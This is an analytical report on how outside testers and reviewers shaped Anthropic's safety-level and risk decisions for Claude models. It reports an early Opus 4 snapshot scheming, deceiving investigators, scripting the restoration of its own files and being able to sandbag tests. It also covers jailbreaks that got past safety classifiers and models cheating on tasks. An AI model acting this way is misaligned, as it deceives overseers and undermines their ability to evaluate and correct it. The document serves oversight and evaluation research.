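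In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic no longer mentioned the other test it had set in advance, an uplift of more than 2, or compared the new result with it. It also changed the Opus 4.5 score from 0.668 to 0.61 and the number of critical failures from 5.8 to 5.6, without explaining why. These changes may be corrections or may come from a new scoring method, but readers can't tell which.

A second trial tested creativity. Anthropic gave 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on new biological workflows, with or without Claude. Several experts, including former government staff, graded the reports independently. Anthropic had decided it would need to see both a significant difference between the groups and some participants who fully succeeded.

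The people using Claude scored about twice as high as the others, but the graders did not broadly consider any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. If they had praised even a few plans, the result might have met Anthropic's threshold, so their judgement probably mattered more than the average scores. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 did not differ significantly.

Anthropic also expanded its red-teaming from one expert to more than a dozen, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers. They examined the whole process of making and spreading a biological weapon. Most agreed that Opus 4.6 could speed up research by summarising papers and producing many ideas, but they did not find that it could consistently produce original ones. It was also overconfident, invented citations and was poor at telling good ideas from implausible ones.

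Anthropic wrote that it had used these findings, together with quantitative modelling of the risk, to estimate that the model's help to attackers was below the ASL-4 threshold. That statement is clearer than anything it published about how Deloitte's report affected the Opus 4 decision. It shows that Anthropic relied on the red-teamers, but not that Anthropic would have chosen ASL-4 without their findings.

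CAISI, working with other parts of the US government, again red-teamed the model's biology capabilities for a week. It tested whether the model, Opus 4.6, could give biology experts accurate protocols and ideas they could act on, but Anthropic did not publish the result. More is known about CAISI's cybersecurity tests, in which it found new vulnerabilities in real software. That finding could not have triggered ASL-4 because the policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks.

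CAISI and the British institute also tested Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 for misalignment and for weaknesses in the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic did not list AI research among the subjects these testers covered. Its conclusion that Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4 rested mainly on a survey of its own staff, so outsiders had little chance to change that part of the decision.

### Could an outside finding have led to ASL-4?

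If Anthropic had had neither the human trials nor the red-teaming for Opus 4.6, the remaining public evidence would have been automated tests that could no longer rule out ASL-4. Under its own policy, Anthropic would then have had to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold. Together, the experts' findings therefore mattered more to this decision than outside findings had to the ASL-3 decision for Opus 4, where other evidence also pointed to the higher level.

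It is less certain that Anthropic would have followed the rule, because that would have meant withholding its best model until it had defined and built new protections. It might instead have commissioned another trial or found a different argument, and within weeks it had replaced the policy. In the closest real example, the Opus 4.5 decision, Anthropic responded to an expert's warning with more testing.

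Anthropic was also expressing less confidence that its models were below CBRN-4. In the Opus 4.5 system card, it described current models as "significantly far away" from CBRN-4. Three months later, in the corresponding passage, it called them only "short of" it. It expected the next models to be harder to assess.

The last decision under the old policy was for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released on February 17, 2026, a week before version 3.0 took effect. Anthropic used only automated tests and did not arrange government testing before release, because it did not consider the model at the frontier. It chose ASL-3 mainly because Sonnet 4.6 generally scored no higher than Opus 4.6, so the decision depended indirectly on the experts who had examined Opus 4.6.

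Anthropic overstated this comparison when it wrote that Sonnet 4.6 performed below earlier models in all its weapons tests. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.593 on creative biology, compared with 0.524 for Opus 4.5, and did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on one virology task. These exceptions probably did not affect the level, since Sonnet 4.6 was well behind Opus 4.6 on Faculty's tasks.

The table lists the decisions in order, with a dash where evidence is missing. Outsiders may still have influenced a decision where the table shows a dash or a result is unpublished.

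| Model | Released | Outside testers | Published finding | Level | Apparent effect on the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | — | — | ASL-2 | — |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | British institute; METR | — | ASL-2 | — |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | American and British institutes | Mostly below experts in biology; safeguards easy to get around; British biology results unpublished | ASL-2 | Consistent with the level, but no documented link |
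| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Deloitte | ASL-3 not warranted | ASL-2 | Supported the decision and may have been necessary |
| Claude Opus 4 (ASL-4 question only) | May 2025 | Unnamed expert; American and British institutes | Expert found it similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet; institutes' results unpublished | ASL-3 | Supported ruling out ASL-4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No new government testing or red-teaming | None | ASL-3 | Anthropic relied on earlier work on Opus 4 |
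| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | — | High scores on virology tasks that outsiders helped build | ASL-3 | Possible influence through test design |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Unnamed expert; CAISI; British institute; Deloitte designed a trial | Some credible ideas for enhanced threats; uplift of 1.97; institutes' results unpublished | ASL-3 | The expert's warning did not raise the level |
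| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | More than a dozen experts; CAISI; British institute; Deloitte designed a trial | Useful but not consistently creative; 6.6 critical failures; CAISI's biology results unpublished | ASL-3 | Main support for ruling out ASL-4 on weapons |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | No government testing or red-teaming before release | None | ASL-3 | Indirect, through the comparison with Opus 4.6 |

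## When did outside findings change something other than the level?

Outsiders more clearly affected how Anthropic trained and protected Claude Opus 4 than which safety level it assigned. Government testers and independent researchers found weaknesses in the filters that ASL-3 requires, and Anthropic fixed them. Biosecurity specialists helped decide what those filters should block. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, advised against deploying an early version of Opus 4. Anthropic changed the model's training before release, though it had also noticed much of the behaviour Apollo found.

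### Apollo Research's warning

Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early snapshot of Opus 4 in case its own staff had blind spots. Apollo's simulated scenarios let a model scheme, which Apollo defines as pursuing a goal by deceiving or sabotaging the people in charge of it. Some prompts told the model that only its goal mattered. Others just stated a goal, and one task had a version with no goal.

The snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any leading model Apollo Research had studied, and sometimes kept deceiving when questioned. Apollo's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, published after the release, describes the most extreme case, set at a fictional farming company. The model forged a binding commitment to animal welfare, drafted a press release about it, and wrote a script to restore its own files if they disappeared. The plan would probably have failed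 even in this simple test, because the model set up part of it incorrectly.

Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally" because it schemed so often. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming.

Anthropic published this advice in the system card, and journalists reported it. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) made clear that the advice concerned an early version of the model, but Apollo later wrote that people had sometimes misunderstood it. The Opus 4 that Anthropic released was a later version, so the release did not go against the advice. Anthropic has not said whether its employees used the early snapshot for their own work.

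### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic called the increase in scheming since Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning". It blamed the behaviour largely, though not entirely, on the snapshot's tendency to follow harmful system prompts, the top-level instructions that developers give a model. While investigating, it found it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained such prompts. Anthropic restored the dataset and changed the training in several other ways. It reported that the final model very rarely followed harmful system prompts.

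Anthropic would probably have made these changes without Apollo, since it wrote that the findings "largely mirrored" what its own staff had seen. In its later pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic said that early alignment tests had influenced training mainly at a high level, such as in how much harmlessness training it used. It did not separate Apollo's contribution from that of its own tests.

When Anthropic released Opus 4, nobody had reported results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Apollo had not shared the tests' full details, so Anthropic probably could not have rerun them. One advantage of withholding the details is that a developer cannot train a model to pass tests the developer has not seen. Anthropic relied on similar scenarios of its own and concluded that the final model now behaved roughly like its other deployed models.

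Apollo Research then tested the released model. Across seven tasks, scheming fell by about half when the prompt did not press the model to pursue its goal, but the change was not statistically significant when the prompt pressed it hard. Even the lower rate was higher than that of any Claude Sonnet model Apollo had tested, so Anthropic's conclusion was too favourable, at least for these tests.

The results also don't fit Anthropic's explanation well. If the snapshot had schemed mainly because it obeyed its instructions too readily, the new training should have reduced scheming most where the instructions were strongest. But Apollo's prompts named goals such as spreading renewable energy, and training a model to refuse openly harmful instructions may not change how it responds to such prompts.

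Apollo itself later described its advice as a "soft recommendation" and was still unsure whether it had been too cautious. In hindsight, it would have recommended investigating the cause and doing more safety training before deployment, which is close to what Anthropic did.

### Why the warning could not change the level

The weapons threshold that put Opus 4 under ASL-3 was about what people could do with the model's help. Because Anthropic also counted scores from versions without safety training, the model's honesty and willingness to help did not directly affect the level.

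Under version 2.2 of the policy, evidence about a model's goals formally mattered only at the AI research thresholds. If a model reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have to identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic judged that Opus 4 was below that threshold. In the pilot report, it wrote that its assessment of the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 was not "currently load-bearing" under the policy.

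Apollo did not know the snapshot's level and gave no advice about it. A higher level would also have been a poor remedy, because the ASL-3 filters block help with biological weapons and would not stop a model from lying to its user.

Deception could have affected the level in one indirect way. Apollo found that the snapshot could "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test, when it learned that a high score would lead people to withdraw it. A model that did this on weapons tests would look safer than it was. Anthropic therefore reviewed a sample of transcripts from its weapons, cyber and AI research tests and found no sign of this reasoning. On one influenza test, a version without safety training planned to give less detailed answers in about 2% of transcripts, but its reason was to avoid harm.

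Sandbagging could hardly have misled Anthropic about whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, because the model received them anyway. It could have affected the decision to rule out ASL-4 for Opus 4, or the decision to keep Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, which was based partly on Sonnet 4's lower scores. Anthropic described the transcript review only for Opus 4. In simulated conversations, Sonnet 4 remarked more often than Opus 4 that a situation seemed fictional (18 examples against 5). However, Sonnet 4 generally did better on the alignment tests that Anthropic ran on both models, and nothing published suggests that it underperformed on purpose.

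### Weaknesses in the ASL-3 filters

The main ASL-3 safeguard against misuse is Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that scan what users send and what Claude writes, and block content that could help someone make a biological weapon. Outsiders tested them by looking for "universal jailbreaks", methods that get past the safeguards on most questions in a subject.

CAISI and the British AI Security Institute had unusually good access for this work. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave them several versions of the filters, models with and without protection, internal documents, and the filters' scores for each attempt. The institutes found a range of weaknesses, some before Anthropic released the protected models and some after. Anthropic patched some individually, but one universal jailbreak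 exposed a more basic problem, so the company restructured its safeguards instead of only blocking that method.

Outside influence is better documented here than for any decision about levels, because Anthropic wrote that the discovery "prompted" the redesign. Both governments endorsed Anthropic's account. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, credits CAISI's research and evaluations with "concrete security improvements". The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* stresses the value of deep access. But both documents refer readers to the companies' posts for details, so nearly everything the public knows about the repairs comes from Anthropic.

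Bug-bounty participants, whom Anthropic pays for reporting flaws, also attacked the filters. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) records that the pre-launch programme on Sonnet 3.7 had ended by May 22, when Anthropic replaced it with one on Opus 4. Rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000 and were higher for methods that worked on more questions and got better answers.

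Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that the bounty and other red-teaming uncovered a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that Anthropic had found an effective fix for each. The report describes an earlier public challenge on chemical weapons questions. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four did so on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours. The filters that Anthropic later put on Opus 4 were smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to defeat.

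Attacks by outsiders can also help Anthropic block attacks it has not yet seen. In one experiment, the company trained a filter on variations of older attacks from outside red-teamers, then tested it on newer ones. The share of newer attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the filter also wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of difficult but harmless biology questions, up from 17.9%.

A jailbreak may also help an attacker less than it seems to. Anthropic split 24 novices into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. Those who used a jailbreak on a protected model did no better than those with only the internet, even though the jailbreak group had an extra day because of technical problems. Those with an unprotected model did significantly better than both. A trial with groups this small could easily have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic warned against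 assuming that other jailbreaks would be as weak.

### Meeting the standard

None of these findings could show whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Under version 2.2 of the policy, that decision was separate from the decision about whether the safeguards were adequate. Each had its own report, though the same two executives made both decisions.

An outside tester who found a serious weakness in the filters could still have delayed the release of Opus 4 without changing its level. If Anthropic could not show that its safeguards met the standard, it had to restrict deployment. It could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, but if those were inadequate, it had to withdraw the model until it could meet the standard.

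How likely this was depended on how strictly Anthropic read its standard, which required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic took this to mean that safeguards should put significant obstacles on the most likely routes to harm, and acknowledged that stricter readings were possible. It expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. On this reading, Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards quickly after a successful attack, but the attack did not by itself mean that they had failed. The 2023 policy was stricter because it would have barred release if expert attackers extracted seriously dangerous help.

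Anthropic has not published which weaknesses the institutes found before May 22 or how serious each one was, so it is unclear whether the filters would have met even the looser standard at launch without the institutes' help.

### What the filters were meant to stop

Before building the filters, Anthropic had to decide what kind of help would be most dangerous. It consulted Deloitte and SecureBio, and attended a meeting that the Frontier Model Forum organised with a wider group of experts. Their advice that long, repeated assistance was the main danger had already shaped the capability tests. Anthropic called these consultations "key" to meeting the part of the ASL-3 standard that requires a company to map likely threats.

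Anthropic assumed that a novice would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. It therefore did not design the filters to withhold single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula of a well-known nerve agent, though the filters often block these anyway. It concentrated on universal jailbreaks because a jailbreak that works on only one question would not get someone through a long project. The specialists' advice influenced which attacks Anthropic paid researchers to look for and which it treated as urgent.

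Anthropic admitted that this assumption could be wrong, because a novice might use the model briefly to draw up a good plan, then carry it out over months without further help. The company provisionally left this threat out of its main analysis, and said that its protection was weaker where a little guidance would be enough.

The two-day planning trial gives some reason to worry about this, since Opus 4 helped people considerably even in that short time. But in later testing, the filters blocked every prompt or answer sampled from an internal trial on planning an attack, so they should stop much of this help too, unless the user has a jailbreak. For a short project, the jailbreak would only need to work briefly.

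Anthropic keeps the details of its threat models secret, so it is hard to tell how far the specialists changed its view. The company might have reached the same view by itself, since making a weapon obviously takes many steps. The specialists' influence also carries a risk, because if they underestimated how much a short conversation can help, both the capability tests and the filters may fail to account for it.

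### Do these effects matter more than the level?

One can reasonably object that better filters and training protect the public more than a change of label does. If anyone could get past the filters, ASL-3 would do little to prevent misuse. The filters also have to be switched on, which the models' official level did not ensure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people had access to its models.

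The policy requires these safeguards only once Anthropic has set the level. Under ASL-3, the company had to show that its filters worked, restrict the model if it could not, and review the safeguards at least once a year. Under ASL-2, it could run the same filters voluntarily and stop at any time.

This reply is strongest for Sonnet 4. Anthropic had no duty to put the ASL-3 filters on that model unless someone showed that it might be too capable for ASL-2, however many flaws outsiders found in the filters. The reply is weaker for Opus 4, because Anthropic had decided to protect its next top model before it knew whether the policy would require it. It does not apply to Apollo's warning, because Anthropic changed the model's training even though no safety level required it.

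## What happened when outside reviewers disputed Anthropic's reasoning?

METR criticised Anthropic's risk arguments in three reviews between October 2025 and May 2026, but accepted the company's conclusion each time. Anthropic answered some of the objections, and METR expected the company to correct parts of what it had published, but none of Anthropic's determinations changed. The sharpest dispute was over whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic had answered that question mainly by asking 16 of its own employees.

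### A survey of 16 employees

By February 2026, Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer show its limits. Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey to decide whether the model had reached AI R&D-4, the threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research. On February 10, Anthropic announced that the model had not reached it. Anthropic used the survey again in its first Risk Report, dated the same month, where it rated the risk from automated research "very low", the lowest of the report's four ratings.

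The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was 0.1% would both have chosen it.

Five of the 16 participants gave a different answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic wrote in the Risk Report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that, after the follow-up, 15 participants put the chance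 below 50% and one did not directly answer.

Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk. If any of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the main outside critique of this survey, treats the follow-up as a minor problem. METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

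METR also thought the survey's framing could lead staff to understate what the model could do. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the top that it was one of the main inputs to the decision on whether to rule ASL-4 in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not object to Anthropic telling staff the survey's purpose in itself.

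The title suggests that Anthropic designed the survey for its old policy, which required a yes-or-no decision about a threshold. An answer of "below 50%" is more useful for such a decision than for estimating the size of a risk. But even the old policy required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold, and answers from a group of employees who each saw a 45% chance would have been weak evidence of that.

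### METR's verdict

METR concluded that the Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Based only on the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed with that rating. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. The public had also been using the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

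Two of METR's objections would have applied even if the survey had been perfect. The first was that Anthropic considered only full automation. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of the research, AI progress could speed up enormously without full automation. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force since February 24, already treated a doubling of the rate of AI progress as a way of reaching the threshold. In the Risk Report, Anthropic therefore argued against a narrower danger than the one in its policy.

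METR also questioned Anthropic's use of AI research as an "early proxy" for other kinds of research. Anthropic assumed that if a model could not automate AI research, the field the company understands best, it would not soon be able to automate research in other dangerous fields either. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing the fields. It did not investigate the point deeply because it lacked expertise in subjects such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

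METR also objected, from its experience running randomised trials with software developers, that people may misjudge AI's effect on their own work. This is a good reason to distrust a survey as the main evidence, but it does not show that the employees underestimated Opus 4.6, since people who misjudge the effect can err in either direction.

METR picked out five main claims in Anthropic's argument and agreed with four. It was uncertain about the one connecting the survey to the rating, which was that a model's inability to fully automate research is enough to consider the risk low. Anthropic also made a stronger claim in the report's summary than in the passage METR examined. It wrote in the summary that the model was "far from" being able to fully automate research, but in the passage only that the model was neither at that point nor very close to it.

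METR did not label any of its objections "critical", its most serious label, which it reserves for a problem likely to change the main conclusion. But METR wrote that without outside evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not reassured it. Anthropic sent some unpublished material, including details of how its staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this helpful but still needed the outside evidence to conclude that the risk was very low.

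Some of that outside evidence did not exist when Anthropic made its determination in February. Months of uneventful public use can show afterwards that Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6, but there will be no such record for the next model on the day of its release. METR's own tests are more useful for these decisions because an outside tester can run them before release if a company gives it access.

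### Nine objections and two corrections

METR's official review began on March 6, 24 days after the determination, when Anthropic shared an unpublished document with supporting evidence. A small METR team could discuss it with Anthropic's staff on Slack. METR sent a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft review on April 14. On April 27, it sent Anthropic two finished versions. One assessed the Risk Report as it stood, and the other assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections. METR published both on May 8 and recommended that readers use the first. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the Risk Report nor the review covered.

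The original review contained five significant objections and four minor ones. METR dropped one of each from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to fix them:

| Problem in the Risk Report | METR's label | Expected correction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a participant who never directly answered as someone who had ruled the threshold out | Significant | Make the missing answer clear |
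| The survey asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model, but the report left out that word | Minor | Add "modest" |

Both corrections concerned how Anthropic described the survey. The seven remaining objections were about the survey's design and what Anthropic inferred from the results. Anthropic could not redesign a survey its staff had already completed, but it could have run a second one or added an argument about research speeding up without being fully automated.

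It is also unclear whether Anthropic made the two corrections. In May, METR still expected the public report to change. Anthropic's policy page has a log that recorded updates that spring to related documents, such as its safety roadmap, but as of May 26 the log had no entry for a revised February Risk Report. Anthropic may have replaced the file without logging the change, so this is only weak evidence that it had not yet made the corrections.

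METR also recommended that future surveys ask more people, use neutral wording, and describe how long participants had used the model and with what access. It wanted the surveys to either include an option such as "below 1%" or let participants enter any percentage. It is unclear whether Anthropic's later surveys followed this advice. The original question would be less useful now anyway, since Anthropic's threshold is no longer about replacing entry-level researchers.

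The other evidence Anthropic collects shows more signs of change. METR had suggested tracking figures that might give earlier warning, such as spending on the various inputs to AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* later proposed publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The last is close to METR's suggestion. But Anthropic presented the measurements as a way to inform the public while the world considers slowing AI development, so it may have chosen them for its own reasons.

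Anthropic also clarified its AI research threshold on April 2, eight days after METR sent its list of disagreements, but the timing is probably a coincidence. The new text specified that "doubling" referred to overall progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. Anthropic said that readers, whom it did not name, had noticed the ambiguity after version 3.0 came out. METR might have been among them, but its published objection was that the Risk Report neglected partial automation, which the clarification did not address.

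### Earlier disputes about sabotage

METR's two earlier reviews dealt with sabotage, meaning actions a model takes by itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 28, 2025), examined Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR read unredacted drafts, interviewed key employees, and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report or the documents behind it, and saw the internal evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below the ASL-4 threshold for autonomy.

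METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how much the company could learn from a model's visible reasoning. METR thought Anthropic might be overconfident that it would notice signs of misaligned goals. This slightly reduced METR's confidence in the conclusion, but METR still considered the risk low, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

Some smaller disputes also remained in the published version. Anthropic had cited the ease of jailbreaking Opus 4 as one sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR replied that this was barely evidence, because how easily people can trick a model has little to do with how capable it is.

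Anthropic responded more fully to this review than to the one in May 2026. An earlier version of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed three significant and nine minor ones, some of them new, so more than 11 of the original 23 had been removed. Anthropic dealt with many of those by revising its report, and with others in conversation or in writing. On METR's recommendation, it also stated in the public report that it had given METR details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, but it kept those details redacted.

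In March 2026, METR reviewed the February 11 and March 3 versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. METR made two major objections in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. It doubted how much Anthropic's alignment tests could show, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. METR also knew of some low-severity bad behaviour, such as cheating on tasks, that the tests had not caught, and suspected there might be more.

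The other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. The main evidence was again a small survey of employees, which METR did not think would reliably catch worrying new abilities. METR had already criticised this kind of evidence when it reviewed the automated-research section that spring.

METR and Anthropic settled some of the other points in private correspondence. For example, METR had wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did, and it withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained why. In reply to another point, Anthropic disclosed that one set of sabotage experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower than Anthropic had reported. METR became slightly less worried about the ability those experiments tested, but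 more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from sabotage by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. As in the May review, METR relied partly on events after the release.

| Review | What METR examined | Main dispute | Response | Conclusion both accepted |
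|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Drafts of the pilot sabotage report on Opus 4 and 4.1 | What Anthropic could learn from a model's visible reasoning | Listed issues fell from 23 to 12 | Sabotage risk was low |
| March 2026 | Two versions of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Strength of the alignment tests; limits of the model's abilities | Anthropic prepared a revised version and answered some points privately | Sabotage risk was very low but not negligible |
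| May 2026 | Automated-research section of the February Risk Report | Whether a staff survey could support the rating | METR expected two corrections | Risk from automated research was very low |

### SecureBio and the weapons sections

METR did not review the February Risk Report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. In one of them, Anthropic called the risk from novel weapons low, "but with substantial uncertainty", which was the most uncertain of the four ratings. A mistake there could matter more than one in the automated-research section, and finding it would take different expertise.

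SecureBio, which helped write many of Anthropic's biology tests, has since reviewed this part of a Risk Report. It used the unpublished data behind Anthropic's determination and received answers to follow-up questions. That access lets an outsider check whether Anthropic has described its evidence fairly, which nobody can do from a system card. It is not clear that the review changed Anthropic's assessment.

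SecureBio knows the tests unusually well, but that familiarity also makes it less independent, because it might be slower than an outsider to notice if one of its own tests measured the wrong skill. According to its published principles for assessing models, SecureBio discloses its funding and other possible conflicts of interest, and does not accept money that depends on its results. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information from a public report, but they may not conceal unfavourable findings.

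### Anthropic's right to veto a review

Anthropic had more control over METR's work than SecureBio's principles would allow. It could have vetoed publication of METR's May 2026 review. It could also have redacted sensitive information, though METR would have been free to disclose that it had done so. Anthropic published no objection of this kind, and METR reported that nothing was redacted.

A veto can affect what a reviewer writes even if it is never used, because a reviewer who wants to publish has a reason to avoid provoking the company. METR's verdict was blunt, which suggests that the veto did not soften its main criticism. A veto also makes a set of favourable reviews harder to interpret, because readers may never see the unfavourable ones. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if it never appeared.

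METR described the veto as part of a pilot and said it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions. Five months later, Anthropic still had a veto over METR's review of part of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers reported no redactions and no changes to their conclusions, although they made small edits in response to Anthropic's comments. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and expected later reviews to follow different terms.

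The terms had changed by November 5, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much deeper study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic could redact confidential information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

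Readers of the May review could follow nearly every step of METR's argument, because much of it concerned a questionnaire that METR could describe in full. In November, METR knew far more, but readers could check less of its reasoning. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

### Why the determination stood

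The disagreement test applies only when a company and its critic hold different positions. In May 2026, METR accepted the rating that Anthropic had already given, so the unchanged rating does not show that Anthropic ignored METR. They did disagree about the reasons for the rating, and METR expected Anthropic to address two of nine objections.

Anthropic had moved further in October 2025, though the counts are only a rough guide, since a reviewer can split one complaint into several. The timing probably helps explain the difference. METR was commenting on drafts in 2025, but by the spring of 2026 it was commenting on a report Anthropic had already published, about a model that people were already using.

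Without outside evidence, METR might have reached the opposite conclusion. Even then, the practical effect might have been small. The old policy required an account of misalignment risks at AI R&D-4, and Anthropic published a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 the same day it announced the determination. It had promised such a report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. As with the ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4, Anthropic had done much of the required work before an outsider could show that it was necessary. Under the new system, doubt about the model's limits would have required more comprehensive Risk Reports from Anthropic.

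By November, METR disagreed with more than Anthropic's reasoning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on July 15, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in its amended share prospectus that it had met its AI research threshold.

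This is the closest METR's published criticism has come to preceding a change in a determination. Anthropic must have known METR's view before November 5, because it had the right to redact the review. But Anthropic based its statement on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, while METR was judging models from July. METR had also studied Anthropic's internal data, so the same evidence could have persuaded each separately.

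## Have outside findings changed Anthropic's risk ratings since February 2026?

Outside findings have probably changed Anthropic's risk ratings once. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran one of those tests and reported the incident, but Anthropic found the other incidents itself. In most of the year's other decisions, outside results matched Anthropic's conclusions. They also probably helped persuade the company to restrict biology research on a model it considered below the threshold for novel weapons.

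### METR's tests of Mythos 5

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first new leading model since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February. It was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, for defensive work. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also judged the model to be below the thresholds for AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2).

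Anthropic released its next leading model on June 9 in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had extra filters for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without some of those filters, and only vetted partners could use it.

Before Mythos 5 was released, METR tested an early version on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of them about research and development. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about how to measure success and which information mattered most. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks".

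Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had taken METR's results into account and that they were consistent with its own decision. This was fairly weak support for the decision, because METR's tasks were not hard enough to find the limit of the model's abilities. METR said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. METR also thought the model fitted the existing trend in AI progress, but based this partly on evidence from Anthropic.

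Anthropic would almost certainly have reached the same decision without METR. Its main reason was that its staff had used Mythos 5 heavily and did not think it was close to replacing them. For example, Anthropic found that the model stated an unverified guess as fact in 41 of 886 sampled everyday uses. Anthropic also saw no sign that AI had doubled the pace of its progress. On its index of many benchmarks, Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and the best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.9, and both were about equally far above the earlier trend.

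Anthropic would have found a warning from METR harder to answer. Mythos 5 had passed the thresholds on all but one of Anthropic's automated research tasks, so those tests no longer offered any reassurance. If METR had found that the model could run a research project for weeks, Anthropic could have responded only with the index, its staff's impressions and some internal measures it keeps secret.

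### Outside evidence on novel weapons

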